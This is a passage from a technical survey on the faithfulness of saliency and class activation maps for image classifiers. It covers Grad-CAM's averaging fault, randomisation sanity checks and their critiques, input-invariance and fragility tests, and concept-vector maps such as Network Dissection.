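Workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be the larger of the two for 16 of the 20 classes, and the more focused on the object for 18. They also found its highlights smoother and rounder for most classes. The potted plant is an exception, and one published example suggests why. Grad-CAM highlighted only the plant, as if the network had relied on nothing else, but HiResCAM showed that other parts of the picture had also raised the score. Grad-CAM can therefore miss background that the network used, as well as highlight an object that it did not use.

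Draelos and Carin suggest that Grad-CAM's maps spread because averaging puts too much emphasis on a few feature maps, and these may cover more of the object than the network used. They base this on worked examples and don't test it separately. In chest CT scans, the error can make Grad-CAM highlight the wrong organ. For two lung abnormalities, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall, with the same network and the same scan. A radiologist might reject a sound network after seeing the Grad-CAM map.

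### A network with no access to the bottom of the picture

Taimeskhanov and colleagues approached the problem by cutting a network's connections to part of the image. They began with a theorem about a small network with one convolutional layer of $V$ filters, a ReLU, max pooling and a single linear layer. All its weights are random, with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, except that the linear layer's weights for the lower half of the feature maps are zero. If there are more than 20 filters, the expected value of the Grad-CAM map at cell $(i,j)$ satisfies

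$$\mathbb{E}[L(i,j)] \;\ge\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m \rVert.$$

Here the feature maps have $h \times w$ cells before pooling and $h' \times w'$ after it, and $\lVert m \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squared pixel values in the patch the cell is computed from. The right-hand side doesn't depend on whether the cell is in the upper or the lower half. Grad-CAM's expected value is therefore positive wherever the patch isn't completely black, including places that can't affect the score.

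The proof depends on the ReLU at the end of Grad-CAM. Each feature map's weight is an average of random numbers and zeros, so it is as likely to be negative as positive, and so is the weighted sum at any cell. The ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the expected value is positive, and it is larger where the filters respond more strongly. The number 20 comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which the proof uses to show that the filters' response is rarely very small. The expected value is also positive with fewer filters.

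The theorem holds on average over many random networks. In any one of them, a given cell in the lower half has roughly an even chance of being coloured. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only untrained networks with a single linear layer, so they also trained a realistic network.

The experiment used a version of VGG-16 whose last feature maps have 14 × 14 cells. In the first fully connected layer, the weights for the lower nine rows of cells were fixed at zero throughout training. The top five rows still receive some information from further down the image, because the filters of successive layers overlap. Only the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, have no path to the output. The network is still a reasonable classifier, with 66.5% accuracy on ImageNet's validation images, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the zeroed weights.

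Taimeskhanov and colleagues then made two sets of 100 pictures, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind at the bottom. For STACK-MIX, they joined strips from two ImageNet photographs. For STACK-GEN, they had an image generator draw one animal on top of the other. They scored each map by taking the square root of the sum of its squared values in the bottom strip, then dividing by the same quantity for the whole map. This score can differ from the share of the colour that falls in the strip. In the four-cell example, the lower row of the Grad-CAM map contains half of the total but has a score of $2/\sqrt{8}$, or 0.71.

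The table gives the average scores multiplied by 100. The last row is a calculated reference, the square root of 54/224.

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| Uniform map | 49.1 | 49.1 |

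Every method that gives each feature map a single weight coloured the part of the image that couldn't have affected the output. Avoiding gradients hardly helped Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, because they still apply one weight to the whole map. Eigen-CAM did slightly worse than a map that colours every pixel equally, which isn't surprising because it uses neither the class score nor any of the layers that Taimeskhanov and colleagues had altered.

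The pictures were designed to provoke the error by including a second animal that activates the same feature maps as the first. The measure's scores might be lower on a photograph with plain grass at the bottom. But the measure is lenient in one way. The lower nine rows of cells have no effect on the network's class score, yet the bottom strip of pixels covers fewer than four of them, so colour on the other disconnected rows mostly doesn't count against a method.

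*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) found the same fault with a different design. The researchers arranged four photographs in a grid and gave each its own classification head, the final part of the network that computes class scores, so pixels in one photograph couldn't affect another's score. They put the same class in the top left and bottom right corners and made maps for the top left score. Grad-CAM highlighted both corners. LayerCAM, which weights each cell by its own gradient, didn't have this problem. The averaging fault appeared even with ResNet-152, which normally avoids it by pooling over the whole image, because the separate heads made the gradients unequal.

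### A cell is not a patch of pixels

HiResCAM scored a perfect 0.0 on Taimeskhanov and colleagues' test, but its map was always blank over the bottom 61% of the image. Only 24% of the image had no connection to the output, so more than a third could affect the output but never be highlighted.

The mismatch arises when we enlarge the grid of cells to the size of the image. The fifth row of cells covers roughly pixel rows 65 to 80, but information from as far down as pixel row 170 can reach the top five rows of cells. Suppose a detail at pixel row 150 activates a cell in the fifth row. HiResCAM correctly credits that cell, which is all the proof guarantees, but the enlarged map then puts the colour far above the detail.

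Global average pooling makes the weights exact for every cell, but each cell still has a receptive field much larger than the patch under it, so the map can still highlight places the network did not use. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that in the worst case a class activation map may not mark the responsible pixel at all. It also describes how the pattern of a map can reflect the shape of the receptive field. For example, the segmentation network DeepLab uses filters with gaps in them, and its class activation maps look like checkerboards even when the object is in one place.

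These are extreme cases, since the pixels near the centre of a receptive field have most of the influence. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) therefore replaces the usual bilinear interpolation, in which each pixel gets its value from the nearest cells only. Its method spreads each cell's value over the image as a bell curve, so even distant cells can contribute to a pixel. The resulting map shows more accurately where the evidence could have come from, but it still can't show which pixels within the bell curve the network used.

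The evidence in a map cell may come from outside the corresponding patch of the input, but many papers still treat cells as patches. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) says that each cell of a 14 × 14 map corresponds to a 16 × 16 patch of the input. It sensibly concludes that, at this resolution, the maps can identify the important region of the hand but not the outlines of the fingers.

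Rao and colleagues make a related criticism that comparisons between methods are uneven, because Grad-CAM normally explains only the layers after the last convolution, while a gradient map has the much harder task of explaining the entire network. When they applied gradient times input (the same product that HiResCAM uses) at the last convolutional layer, it located the right photograph in a grid about as well as Grad-CAM did. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage over pixel methods may therefore come from explaining only a small part of the network.

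### What normalising a map hides

Rescaling a map for display usually means subtracting the smallest value and dividing by the range. For the four-cell example, the displayed maps are

$$\text{Grad-CAM: } \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \text{HiResCAM: } \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

If all the weights were a thousand times smaller, the score would be 0.004 and both pictures would look the same. Rescaling also exaggerates small differences. A map whose values lie between 0.90 and 1.00 is nearly uniform, but after rescaling it runs from the darkest colour to the brightest.

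*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) describes two such problems in maps of defects on wafers. For one network, the Grad-CAM map was almost completely dark because hardly any positive values remained after the ReLU, and rescaling couldn't recover a meaningful ranking of the places. In another check, the maps showed a blob that hardly changed with the type of defect. They seemed to vary more when laid over the image, but most of that variation came from the wafer showing through.

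### The earlier evidence for Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than earlier methods because its maps agreed better with occlusion maps. But the rank correlation was only 0.254, which doesn't rule out the averaging fault. In the four-cell example, setting each cell to zero in turn lowers the score by 4, 0, 0 and 0. The Grad-CAM values for the same cells are 2, 0, 0 and 2. The rank correlation between the two lists is 0.58, so a map that puts half its colour in the wrong place can score more than twice Grad-CAM's reported average on this kind of test.

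A low correlation doesn't prove that a map is wrong about the last layer, either. CAM divides the score exactly in the networks it was designed for, yet its correlation was only 0.208. Occlusion works on pixels, so the displacement between cells and pixels can lower the correlation.

The claim that Grad-CAM is robust rests on the altered photograph that VGG-16 classified as an airliner. The network gave "tiger cat" a probability of only $6.5 \times 10^{-17}$, yet the map for that class still marked the cat, which is useful to someone who wants to find it. But the tiny probability shows only that the class score for "tiger cat" was about 37 lower than the score for "airliner", which plays no part in the cat's map. The map may correctly show that the last layer still responds to the cat, but to explain why the network answered "airliner", we would need the map for "airliner". Guided backpropagation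 was just as stable when the altered panda was classified as a "busby", so stability under such changes isn't obviously a virtue in an explanation.

### Newer tests of faithfulness

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) examines Average Drop, a common test of attribution maps. It measures how much the network's confidence falls when only the parts of the image that the map highlights are left visible. A map that highlights the whole image gets a perfect score because it hides nothing. Even a map with the value 0.5 at all but two pixels scored about as well as real methods on 1,000 ImageNet images.

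This flaw affects comparisons between broad and compact maps. In the study of Bangla sign language, Average Drop was 53.71% for Grad-CAM and 97.40% for the more compact Grad-CAM++ maps. The paper infers that the network uses the whole hand and that the broader maps are therefore more faithful. That may be true, but Average Drop would be lower for the broader maps anyway. Grad-CAM also did better in deletion and insertion tests on the same 200 images. These tests are better evidence for the claim because they remove or restore pixels in order of their importance in the map.

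To test which measures of map quality are reliable, Domeniconi and colleagues made images in which they knew where the evidence was. They placed filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books, using the same backgrounds for all six classes so that only the shape could reveal the class. They then scored maps from ten methods by their similarity to the true shape and checked which measures agreed with those scores. Average Drop agreed least. Their own measure, ARCC, agreed most. It combines a test that removes pixels in order of importance with two others that reward compact and stable maps.

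They also propose RefineCAM, which multiplies the finer maps of earlier layers by the coarse map of a later one. This avoids some of the blur from enlarging a 7 × 7 grid, and RefineCAM did better than existing methods on their measure. However, any mistake in the coarse map carries over. If Grad-CAM highlights a cat that the network did not use, multiplying its map by a sharper one may only give the cat a clearer outline.

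The synthetic pictures provide a weaker guarantee of what a network used than cut connections do. The networks classified about 99% of the test pictures correctly, so they must have used the shapes, but they didn't have to use every part of a shape. A network might recognise a square from one corner, and a map that accurately highlighted only that corner would score lower for leaving out the rest.

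## Do the maps depend on what the network has learned?

Cutting a network's connections to part of the image can expose false highlights, but it requires building and training a special network. An easier check works on any network. We destroy what the network has learned, make a new map for the same picture and see whether the map has changed. If it hasn't, the original map can't have shown anything the network learned.

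*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of whether attribution maps, also called saliency maps, depend on what the network has learned. One replaces the network's weights with random numbers, and the other trains the network on false labels.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight test in two ways. In cascading randomisation, they randomised the layer that computes the class scores, then each layer below it in turn until the whole network was random, and compared the map at each stage with the original. In the layer-by-layer version, they randomised a single layer and left the others as trained, to find out which layers a map depends on.

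For the label test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. Such a network has memorised its training images and does no better than guessing on new ones. In the researchers' example, if the map for a CT scan looks the same whether the network learned from real or randomly assigned diagnoses, the map explains nothing about how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

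The tests on photographs used Inception v3, which was trained on ImageNet and then randomised in 17 steps. Other tests used a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The label test used only these small networks.

They used four measures of how similar two maps were. The first two are Spearman rank correlations, computed with and without the signs of the values, which show whether the maps rank the pixels in the same order of importance. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the maps patch by patch. The last measure correlates the directions of the edges in the two maps. As a check, they compared the gradient maps of 50 images with random noise, and all four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero.

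| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks up | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Map changes but still marks most of the digit | Fail |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs change, outline of the object remains | Signs change, outline remains | Depends on the measure |

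Guided Grad-CAM failed along with guided backpropagation, which supplies its fine detail. In one example, Adebayo and colleagues made guided backpropagation maps of an X-ray for an Inception v4 network that estimates a child's age from the bones. The maps for the trained network and for one with completely random weights looked almost identical.

Adebayo and colleagues set no pass mark, so the verdicts in the table are judgements based on pictures and curves. Grad-CAM's pass is less clear than it looks because, by SSIM, its maps for Inception v3 were among the least changed, together with those of the two methods that failed. Grad-CAM maps are smooth and often have large flat areas, which may give any two of them a high SSIM score.

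### When the signs change and the outline stays

For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depends on whether we keep the signs. Suppose four pixels have the values 9, 8, 0 and 0, and the gradients for the first two are 1 and −1 before randomisation and −1 and 1 after it. Gradient times input gives (9, −8, 0, 0) before and (−9, 8, 0, 0) after. The second map is the exact opposite of the first, but if we plot absolute values, both maps are (9, 8, 0, 0).

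On Inception v3, the rank correlation between the signed maps from the original and randomised networks fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. With absolute values, the correlation stayed high, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied in 2018 that their method passes the cascading test if the comparison uses signed values. They were right about the correlations, but many published maps show absolute values, and a person looking at one of those would see the bird whether or not the layers had been randomised.

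The outline comes from the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$, which multiplies the averaged gradient by the picture (minus the baseline). In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) repeated the test on an Inception network with and without this factor. Without it, the maps looked random from the third stage of randomisation, and their SSIM with the original was almost half as high. They recommend making both versions and comparing them.

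They also tested BERT, a language model they had trained to tell positive sentences from negative ones. Both versions changed as soon as the first layer was random. BERT represents each word by a long list of numbers with no visible pattern. Adding up the attributions for those numbers gives one value per word, and the effect of the factor tends to cancel out in the sum.

### Why an edge detector can persuade a viewer

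An edge detector is a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, without using a neural network or any training. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looked strikingly like some attribution maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants.

In a typical photograph of a bird, many of the strongest edges lie on the bird, so an edge detector would draw the beak and wing even if the network had relied on the branch. A person would use the beak and wing to recognise a junco. When a viewer who knows that the network answered "junco" sees them clearly drawn, the map seems to confirm that the network works sensibly. Adebayo and colleagues describe this as a risk of confirmation bias.

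Convolution can produce such edges without any training. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which nearby units are active. In a uniform area, all the units are in the same state, so the gradient is constant and can change only where the image changes.

A made-up one-dimensional example shows the effect. The filter is (−1, 3, −1), and the pixels in the row are all 1 up to a certain point and all 5 after it.

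| Pixel value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter output before the ReLU | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient of the total | 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The step switches off one unit, and the gradient differs from 1 only at the three pixels that feed into that unit. Adebayo and colleagues tentatively suggest that something similar happens in deeper networks. This can't fully explain the plain gradient's maps, since for a deep random network they look more like noise than like edges.

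### The verdict depends on the pictures

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that an accurate map may look the same for a trained network and a random one. An MNIST picture contains only a digit on a blank background, and a random network may also respond to the digit, so a map could correctly mark the digit for both networks. ImageNet photographs may have a milder form of this problem, because many show a single object in the centre.

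In statistical terms, the task is a confounder. It determines both what the trained network learns and which pictures we use for the test. To isolate the effect of the network, Yona and Greenfeld average over several tasks $t$ that the picture $x$ could have come from:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(t \mid x).$$

Here $S(x; M)$ is the map for picture $x$ and network $M$, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. Adebayo and colleagues' test is the special case that uses only ordinary tasks. Under the new criterion, a method can pass if its maps differ for just one task.

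Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of what it sees:

- One network had to say whether the bottom half of a digit was missing.
- Two networks learned from digits to which a rectangle, a circle or nothing had been added. One had to name the addition and the other the digit, and both were right 99% of the time.
- A ResNet-18 received pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, and had to name the object from a fixed group that included espresso but not baboon. It was right about 77% of the time.

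Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed the test on all of these tasks. For the espresso and the baboon, the trained network's map marked only the espresso, while a random network's map marked both.

The evidence is mostly example pictures, but it refutes the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the network altogether. It doesn't show that the method is a good guide to why a network chose one class over another. Yona and Greenfeld compared maps from different networks, whereas Nie and colleagues compared maps for different classes within one network and found little difference. Both results can be true, because a network trained to disregard baboons may suppress them in its map for every class. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that even the corrected randomisation test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

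The result of this test also depends on the network's architecture. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, randomised three object-detection networks and judged by eye how much the maps for 15 detections changed. Out of a maximum of 7, guided backpropagation scored 7 with EfficientDet-D0, 5 with SSD and 1 with Faster R-CNN, while integrated gradients scored 7, 5 and 5. But EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation has nothing to alter and gives much the same map as the plain gradient. We can therefore learn little from its perfect score there about the method that failed in other networks.

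### Noise gets the best score

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that a map should change when the network does. They object to ranking methods by how much it changes, partly because of how SSIM works. For two patches $A$ and $B$ at the same place in the two maps, SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

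where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the values in each patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. If both maps are independent random noise, the covariance is zero on average and the whole factor is close to zero. A method that ignored the network and drew fresh noise every time would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, as Balduzzi and colleagues found, so part of the plain gradient's good result may come from its speckle.

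Randomising from the top down also leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, whether trained or random, so a faithful map has to leave the lake blank in both cases. Binder and colleagues kept the lower layers of a VGG-16 network, randomised everything from layer 12 upwards five times and made maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The maps still showed the outline of a fish and the features of a face, and still marked the lake and the grass as irrelevant.

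Strong activations also tend to remain influential when the weights above them are random. Binder and colleagues proved that if every activation in one group is at least $K$ times as large as every activation in another, the chance that the weaker group contributes more to a unit above follows the tail of a Cauchy distribution. For $K = 10$ and groups of equal size, this chance is about 3%. It rises to 25% if there are a hundred times as many weak activations as strong ones, so the argument is strongest where activity is concentrated in part of the image.

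In residual networks, skip connections carry signals around a randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores still correlated strongly with the old ones. The network had barely changed, so a method that produced a very different map would have been wrong.

A different kind of test gave the opposite ranking. On the first 1,000 images of ImageNet's validation set, Binder and colleagues replaced the 30 regions with the highest values in each map with blurred copies and measured how far the class probability fell. Guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP did substantially better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. This doesn't fully resolve the doubts about guided backpropagation, because a map that partly redraws the picture gives high values to detailed regions, and blurring them may lower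 the score for almost any class.

Binder and colleagues conclude that we should use the randomisation test only to check whether the weights affect a map at all. If two methods pass, the one whose maps changed more isn't necessarily better.

### Two revised tests

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test so that it could still produce a score. Their Smooth version reduces speckle by averaging the maps from 50 slightly noisy copies of the picture before the comparison. They also randomised the network from the bottom up, so that no trained lower layers remained to shape the result. The SSIM scores of gradient-based methods rose sharply, while those of guided backpropagation hardly changed. This supports the suspicion that noise had helped gradient-based methods in the original test. However, the largest difference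 in SSIM between any two methods fell only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

The Efficient version doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts a map's values into bins, calculates the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram and measures how much that entropy rises when the whole network is random:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)},$$

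where $e$ is the original map and $\hat{e}$ the new one. A random network's output is less certain, so Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful map to become more disordered. By this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original verdict.

That ranking also needs caution, because the histogram doesn't record positions. If the original map is (2, 0, 0, 2) and the new one is (0, 2, 2, 0), every highlight has moved but the entropy is the same, so the score is 0. Entropy also can't rise as much if the original map is already noisy. In some settings, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and LRP ranked slightly below a map of random numbers.

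Hedström and colleagues then measured how reliable the tests themselves are. They disturbed the images and the weights, and checked whether each test's scores stayed stable under slight disturbance and changed under severe disturbance. A perfectly reliable test would score 1. Over 16 combinations of data, network and mapping method, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69. The Efficient version scored highest in nine combinations and the Smooth version in the other seven, with a top score of 0.74. Some differences were tiny (0.651 against 0.650 in one case), and not all were statistically significant.

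Hedström and colleagues count all the methods, including guided backpropagation, as passing a yes-or-no version of the test. Every method's maps changed to some degree when the weights did.

### Tests on vision transformers

Randomisation tests are still common, and researchers now apply them to vision transformers. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) reports, based on visual inspection, that randomising the attention layers of the transformer DeiT-small from the top down destroyed its maps. A map built from attention weights should change when those weights are randomised, so the result rules out a serious fault but does not show that the map is right.

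*qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows how much the result of a randomisation test can depend on the measure of similarity. Its transformer produces its own map of the image patches, and the paper compared this map before and after randomising all the weights. The rank correlation between the two maps was negative, and only 10.9% of the most important tenth of the patches were the same, close to the 10% expected by chance. Yet the cosine similarity was 0.963, which on its own would suggest that the map hardly depends on what the network has learned. Integrated gradients had a much lower cosine similarity, 0.628.

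Cosine similarity is misleading here because the map is smooth and has no negative values. If two patches have the values 1.1 and 0.9 before randomisation and 0.9 and 1.1 after it, the cosine similarity between the two maps is 0.98, even though the ranking of the patches has reversed.

*Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of the problems Binder and colleagues found with it, and compares maps by rank correlation and edge direction instead. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) still uses the randomisation test on VGG-16, with the last three layers randomised, but only as one of several diagnostics.

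Changing the measure doesn't remove the advantage of noise, however. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) picks ten layers at random and randomises them, in both convolutional networks and transformers. It scores each method by one minus the absolute correlation between the maps from before and after. A method that outputs fresh noise each time would again score close to the maximum of 1. The paper also shuffles the pixels of the test images and checks that the map changes, a test that noise would pass as well.

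### What a pass proves

Passing Adebayo and colleagues' tests shows that the network's weights affect the map, but not that the map marks the right places. Grad-CAM passed, but it also highlighted a part of the image that Taimeskhanov and colleagues had disconnected from the output. The two results are compatible because the weights affect how strongly Grad-CAM emphasises each feature map.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to reporting such maps, calls the checks necessary but not sufficient. Yona and Greenfeld's experiments suggest that a sound method can sometimes fail them. If a map stays the same for a single digit on a blank background, the cause may be the picture rather than the method. A failure is stronger evidence against the method if it recurs with pictures and tasks for which the two networks should clearly use different parts of the picture.

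A failure also matters only if the test randomises the layers we want to know about. Eigen-CAM doesn't use the classifier, so randomising only the classifier can't change its map, but randomising the convolutional layers would.

### Changes that should leave the map alone

Randomisation tests change the network a great deal, and the map should change too. Researchers have also tested whether the map stays the same after changes that don't affect the network's prediction.

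*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) added a constant to the input data, a common step in preparing images. A network can compensate exactly for this shift by adjusting the constants (biases) in its first layer. Suppose the score is $2x$ and a pixel has the value 3, so the score is 6. If we add 10 to the pixel and subtract 20 from the score, the score is still $2 \times 13 - 20 = 6$. The two changes cancel for every value of the pixel, so nothing about the decision has changed.

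The gradient is 2 in both cases, but gradient times input goes from 6 to 26. Integrated gradients also gives 26 if the baseline stays at 0, but it gives the correct 6 if we raise the baseline to 10 to match the pixel's shift. Kindermans and colleagues found that many methods gave misleading attributions after such a shift. They propose a requirement called input invariance, which means that a map should respond to a change in the input only as the network does.

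Guided backpropagation would pass this test in the example because every activation after the first layer is unchanged. Integrated gradients with a fixed baseline would fail it, although its signed maps pass the randomisation test. The two kinds of test detect different faults, so one cannot replace the other.

Small changes to a picture can also alter its map without changing the predicted class, as Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2017). According to Kokhlikyan and colleagues, Dombrowski and colleagues found in 2019 that nearly imperceptible changes are enough to manipulate a map.

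The ReLU helps explain how this is possible. When its input moves from −0.001 to 0.001, its output rises by only 0.001, but its gradient jumps from 0 to 1. Across thousands of units, such jumps can alter a gradient map considerably while the scores hardly change. Softplus, a rounded version of the ReLU, has a gradient of almost exactly 0.5 at both points. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that replacing ReLUs with Softplus made the maps better account for how the output changed when they disturbed the input. However, replacing the ReLUs in an existing network changes it slightly, so the maps then describe the altered network rather than the original.

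A fragile map may still be accurate, because the gradient it shows may really have changed. But a reader uses the map to learn why the network chose the class, and two very different maps don't help much when the pictures look identical and get the same label.

In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019), Heo, Joo and Moon showed that further training can change a network's maps for the same pictures while its accuracy holds. Maps can also vary unintentionally, as Arun and colleagues found when they trained the same kind of X-ray network twice. A network with new maps may have learned to use different evidence, or it may still use the old evidence even though the maps no longer show it. An auditor can't tell which from its accuracy. If whoever trained the network has an interest in the result, the auditor needs to change the suspected evidence in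 the pictures and measure how the scores change, even if the map looks reassuring.

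## How does projection onto a concept vector make a map?

A concept map starts from a concept vector $v$ instead of an output, and shows how far the activations at each position extend along $v$. This takes one forward pass and no gradients. The methods differ mainly in how they obtain $v$.

### A dot product at every position

At position $(x,y)$, the values of all the feature maps form a vector $a(x,y)$ with one entry per channel. The concept map is the dot product of this vector with $v$:

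$$M_v(x,y) = v \cdot a(x,y) = \sum_k v_k A_k(x,y).$$

We then enlarge the grid to the size of the image, as with a class activation map. In the two-channel example, $A_1$ is 4 in the top-left cell and $A_2$ is 2 in both bottom cells. For a concept vector of (0.6, 0.8), the map is

$$M_v = 0.6 \cdot A_1 + 0.8 \cdot A_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 2.4 & 0 \\ 1.6 & 1.6 \end{bmatrix}.$$

This is strictly a projection because $v$ has length 1. A longer $v$ would only multiply the whole map by a constant.

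The top-left cell is the brightest, even though the activations in the bottom cells align more closely with $v$ (a cosine of 0.8, compared with 0.6 for the top-left cell). It is brighter than they are only because its activation is twice as long. Dividing each value by the length of $a(x,y)$ would remove this effect, but it would also make a faint trace of the pattern as bright as a strong one. Most methods keep the plain dot product, so a very active cell can look like a good example of the concept even when it only partly matches.

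### Class activation maps as a special case

If $v$ is the list of weights $w^c$ that the output layer uses for class $c$, the formula gives the class activation map. The score from any other $v$ also divides exactly among positions, so we can train any linear detector on the pooled means and divide its output, apart from any bias, among the positions.

Class maps and maps for other concept vectors look alike but support different conclusions. The network computes the weighted sum for a class and bases its answer on it. For any other $v$, only the researcher computes the sum, so a bright cell shows that the concept is present there, but not that the network uses it.

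Zhou and colleagues also trained detectors for short phrases and for written text. Each detector was a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two sets of examples with a flat boundary, and its weights served as $v$. For a short phrase, the positive examples were images whose captions contained the phrase, and the negative examples were random images whose captions contained no relevant words. For written text, the positive examples were 350 Google Street View images that contained text, and the negative examples were random outdoor scenes from another data set.

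They report that the maps marked the text accurately and located even fairly abstract phrases adequately. Their evidence is example pictures, with no scores or separate test images. The two sets of street pictures probably differed in more than text, such as in the number of shopfronts, so the SVM could have learned one of those other differences. A map helps to check this, because a shopfront detector would highlight the whole front and not just the sign.

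### Single channels and weighted combinations

A class's weight vector mixes many channels. Among the channels with the largest weights for "Lakeland terrier", Zhou and colleagues found some that responded to dogs' faces and others to body fur. For "living room", they found channels for sofas, tables and fireplaces. They identified these patterns by looking at the images that activated each channel most.

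*Network Dissection* (2017) turned this kind of inspection into a measurement. It uses Broden, a collection of images in which people have labelled colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes, most of them pixel by pixel. In the terms of the formula, $v$ has a 1 for one channel and zeros elsewhere, so the concept map is just that channel's feature map. The method treats it as an attempt to outline each concept in turn:

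1. Collect the channel's activations at every position in every image, and find the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5% of them exceed.
2. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the labels by interpolation, with each value placed at the centre of its receptive field.
3. Mark the pixels above $T_k$ and compare them with the labelled pixels for the concept.

The comparison uses IoU over the whole data set at once:

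$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |B_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |B_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|},$$

where $B_k(x)$ is the marked region in image $x$ and $L_c(x)$ is the region labelled with concept $c$. A channel that also responds strongly in images without the concept gets a lower score, because those pixels enlarge the denominator. The number of different concepts that match at least one channel then measures how interpretable the layer is.

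According to *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), a channel counts as a detector if its IoU with a concept exceeds 0.04. This threshold is far below the 0.5 that researchers require for boxes around objects. Two regions of equal size have an IoU of 0.04 when about 8% of each region overlaps the other.

Part of the reason is that the marked pixels make up only about 0.5% of the data set. If a concept covers 10% of all pixels, a channel whose strongest activations all fall on it scores at most 0.5/10, or 0.05. If the concept covers more than 12.5%, even that channel would score below 0.04 and fail. The score therefore depends on the concept's size as well as the channel's selectivity, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the channel responds to the wrong things.

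The labels in Broden are another limit. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) acknowledges that a channel will score badly if it matches an understandable concept that Broden doesn't include.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) finds the results less impressive than the idea. Even in a ResNet, the most interpretable network tested, only a small fraction of channels had an IoU above 4% with any concept, and only about a quarter of the concepts matched any channel. The paper also objects that the method doesn't show whether a matching channel contributes to the network's predictions.

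In one experiment, rotating the activation space replaced the channels with mixtures of channels and lost no information, but fewer of these mixtures matched a concept. So the original channels are better candidates for concept vectors than arbitrary directions, though a direction chosen to fit a concept may do better than either.

Net2Vec, from 2018, chooses such directions. It keeps Network Dissection's thresholds and learns a weight for each channel, so that the map is

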